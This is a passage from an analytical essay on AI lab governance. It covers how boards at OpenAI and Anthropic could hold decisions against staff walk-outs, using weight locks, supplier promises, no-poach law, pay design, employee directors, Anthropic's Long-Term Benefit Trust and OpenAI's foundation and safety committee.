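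A lock also does not stop anyone who already has the right to use the model. Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, so staff who moved there could continue much of their old work. Even without such a licence, the lock would help only until a competitor caught up.

Locking the weights works best when the board wants to keep a dangerous model from being used, because leaving an existing model switched off takes very little staff labour. The board would still need the staff to build the next model.

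### Promises from suppliers and investors

Microsoft could have promised OpenAI in advance to keep the computers running under any chief executive the board chose, and not to offer jobs to the whole staff for six months after the board dismissed one. The first promise would have protected the board's outside option, and the second would have worsened the staff's. Investors could also promise not to make their funding depend on a particular person staying in charge.

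But a promise binds only the company that makes it. Salesforce's chief executive also offered to hire OpenAI's researchers in 2023, and the table assumes that other employers would still be worth 55 to the staff. A supplier might also break its promise if it thought the team was worth more than the damages, which a court might not award for years. And it would probably want something in return, such as a say in whom the board dismisses.

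Anthropic's contracts instead give its suppliers rights over its financing, but Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that these rights don't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 reduced this dependence a little. Google and the chipmaker AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares, which counted towards money they had already promised on certain conditions. A walk-out can no longer delay that money, although Google can still withhold another $10 billion if Anthropic doesn't meet Google's conditions. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from all the shares it sold, while $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from the end of September. So if its researchers left, the board could probably keep paying for computers while it looked for new staff.

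### Why labs cannot agree not to hire each other's staff

The board's share in the table would more than double if all the large labs refused to hire people who had walked out. American law forbids the labs from agreeing to do that.

In September 2010 the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to cold-call one another's employees. In December it sued Lucasfilm over a similar agreement. The companies settled and promised to stop, but employees then brought a class action on behalf of about 64,000 technical staff. The evidence included a 2005 email in which Google's co-founder Sergey Brin relayed a warning from Steve Jobs of Apple: "if you hire a single one of these people that means war".

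In 2014 Judge Lucy Koh rejected a $324.5 million settlement as too low. The following year she approved a $415 million settlement with Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe, or about $6,500 per employee before legal fees.

Those companies had mostly agreed not to approach each other's staff, who could still apply for jobs. An agreement among AI labs not to hire anyone from a walk-out would go further. The law generally treats both kinds of agreement between competing employers as illegal, without weighing their benefits, unless a genuine joint project requires them. In 2016 the Department of Justice warned that it would prosecute such agreements as crimes.

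The labs could argue that their agreement protected the public, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Congress could create an exception for AI labs, but that would take away the outside offers that protect all researchers, including those who leave because their lab is careless.

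A cloud supplier's promise to one lab has a better chance in court if the partnership needs the promise and it is no broader than necessary. Any lab can also decide on its own not to hire people from a walk-out, but it has little reason to, since its rivals would hire them instead.

### Pay that depends less on the share price

A board could also make staying more attractive by paying less in shares. For the OpenAI engineer in the earlier example, staying without Altman was worth $425,000 a year and moving to Microsoft was worth $550,000.

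If half of the $500,000 she received in shares each year had instead been a cash bonus for meeting safety targets, staying would have been worth $612,500, and she would have had a financial reason to stay. The bonus changes neither side's outside option, but it reduces her loss when the board makes an expensive decision.

Good safety targets are hard to write. If a bonus depends on having few accidents, staff may report fewer of them. If it depends on test results, the people who receive it are often the ones who design the tests. Outside auditors could set the bonus, but they would still need the staff to tell them what had happened.

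Recruits may also prefer shares. OpenAI's valuation rose more than fourteenfold in the three years after the 2023 share sale, and anyone who took cash instead would have missed most of that gain. A lab that offered less in shares might attract people who care more about safety, but it would lose others to competitors.

The lab could borrow the cash by selling bonds whose interest rate would rise unless an independent auditor confirmed that the board's powers and safety commitments were intact. The Italian power company Enel sold a similar bond in 2019. Its interest rate would rise by a quarter of a percentage point if Enel missed a target for renewable power.

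A penalty of that size would be too small to matter in a walk-out. On $10 billion of bonds it comes to $25 million a year. A rise of five percentage points would cost $500 million a year, which shareholders, including the staff, would notice. But bondholders would then profit if the lab abandoned its mission, so they would have no reason to defend the mission. The lab would also owe interest after a walk-out, just when its revenue was falling. Heavy debt gave Dewey & LeBoeuf's partners good reason to leave, and it might do the same for a lab's staff.

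### Directors elected by staff

A board member elected by the staff could tell the board what staff would do in response to a decision, before the board made one it could not keep in place if they walked out. Staff would still have the same options outside the firm.

Employees in Germany have long elected members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. They elect a third of the board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000. In that second group, the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, breaks ties. Many stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees also had to reserve a third of the seats for employees, but a reform in August 1994 exempted new ones.

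In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared stock corporations founded shortly before and after that reform. Companies with employee directors had more capital, and they didn't pay higher wages for the same workers. The theory of hold-up predicts instead that owners will invest less when staff have more power, because the staff can claim part of the return. One explanation the study offers is that regular contact on the board makes it easier for the two sides to cooperate.

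This is good evidence that giving employees a minority of board seats doesn't lead staff to take the owners' money, but it is weak evidence about walk-outs. Few of these companies depended on people whom a competitor would hire immediately, and the study didn't look at disputes over who should be chief executive.

An employee on the board doesn't necessarily know what colleagues think. Sutskever worked at OpenAI, yet he misjudged how his colleagues would react to Altman's dismissal. They had not elected him, and a director they had elected would have had more reason to find out. But asking them would have revealed the secret plan, and a director who owned shares might have opposed it for the same reasons as other employees.

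### What Anthropic's trust would do

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from financial pressure, not from its own staff. The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through their special share. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. One of them is Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trustees have no say in daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they have to act mainly through the directors they choose.

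In October 2026, before the listing, those directors might not have had the votes to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reported that one of the trust's four seats was empty and that the chief executive broke ties. If the other three directors had opposed the dismissal, Amodei would apparently have had the deciding vote on his own dismissal.

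If the trust filled the seat and its directors dismissed him, staff might threaten to leave. The trust could then replace any of its directors who wanted to back down. This power makes the board harder to pressure into reversing itself than OpenAI's was in 2023, because staff would also have to persuade trustees who have no shares to lose. But the trust has no researchers of its own, and the staff would probably follow the founders.

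The staff may not need to leave, however, because a large majority of shareholders can end the trust and dismiss the directors it chose, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's legal advisers, explains that the required majority grows over time. The full terms were still secret in May 2026. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier criticized Anthropic for never showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

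The employees' special shares let them vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, this gives them more power than a competitor's job offer would, because they can remove the directors and keep their jobs, computers and models.

In terms of the table, suppose the founders and staff would lose 10 through delay and disruption by voting out the trust's directors. Their alternative to a deal is then worth 90 and the board's is worth nothing, so the board's share is (100 + 0 − 90)/2 = 5, compared with 20 if there were no special arrangement.

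The founders would have to agree among themselves, though. Lichtenberg reports that if a majority of them can't agree, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. If leaving Anthropic also means leaving the holding company, five founders who walked out and stayed away would hand control to the trust they were fighting, which gives the founders a strong reason to vote rather than leave.

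The trust should become more independent as the founders depart. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so replacing a whole board by election would take longer. For now, a decision that the founders and most of the staff oppose is unlikely to last.

Fried and Reiter favor the kill switch because directors who know that shareholders can remove them will be less likely to start a disastrous fight. A vote would also do less damage than a walk-out. But they accept that the switch makes it more likely that the trust will do too little for its mission.

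### What OpenAI's foundation would do

OpenAI's investors and staff have no such switch, so staff who want to reverse a dismissal would again have to threaten to leave. The restructuring neither made their skills easier to replace nor stopped competitors from hiring them. If the foundation dismissed Altman now, it could face a staff letter much like the one in 2023.

There might not be a second group of people to stand by the board's decision, either. Fried and Reiter found that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

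*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research suggesting that foundations that own companies protect their missions better when their directors are separate from the companies' managers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The foundation is in a stronger position when it blocks OpenAI from releasing a model, because the staff can't reverse that decision just by resigning or refusing to work. Microsoft's rights could complicate this, and so could a team that leaves to build something similar.

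The committee must know about a danger before it can block anything. Under OpenAI's safety rules, an internal group assesses each model, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it depends largely on staff for the test results. A committee that quarrelled with the researchers might lose its best source of information about the next model.

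### When the staff are right

The power to ignore staff is useful only if the board has good judgment. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that Ben & Jerry's directors began. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about AI safety, so the employees who wanted him back were not necessarily overruling a decision about safety.

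A board can also be too close to the company's managers. The trustees of Anthropic's trust could become too close as well, and a court would be unlikely to correct them. According to *Amoral Drift*, the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. The company and these shareholders might well sue if the trust cost them money, but probably not if the trustees allowed a dangerous product that was profitable.

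Suppose a board decides to release a model that failed its safety tests, and the researchers who ran the tests threaten to resign. They may be the only people outside management who know what happened. A promise by the main supplier not to hire them would weaken their threat as much as it would have weakened the one by Altman's supporters. A second team ready to take over would make them easier to ignore.

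It is safer to strengthen powers to stop something than powers to push it through. The safety committee's power to block a release doesn't weaken researchers who also want to block one. A board or group of staff that wrongly stops a model may waste a lot of money, but it can usually reverse that decision later. A wrong release may be impossible to undo, especially if other people have copied the weights.

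Even a well-protected decision to stop has a limited effect when only one lab makes it. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such boards to rush into any profitable business that a more cautious company gives up. Researchers who resign over the decision could join those companies.
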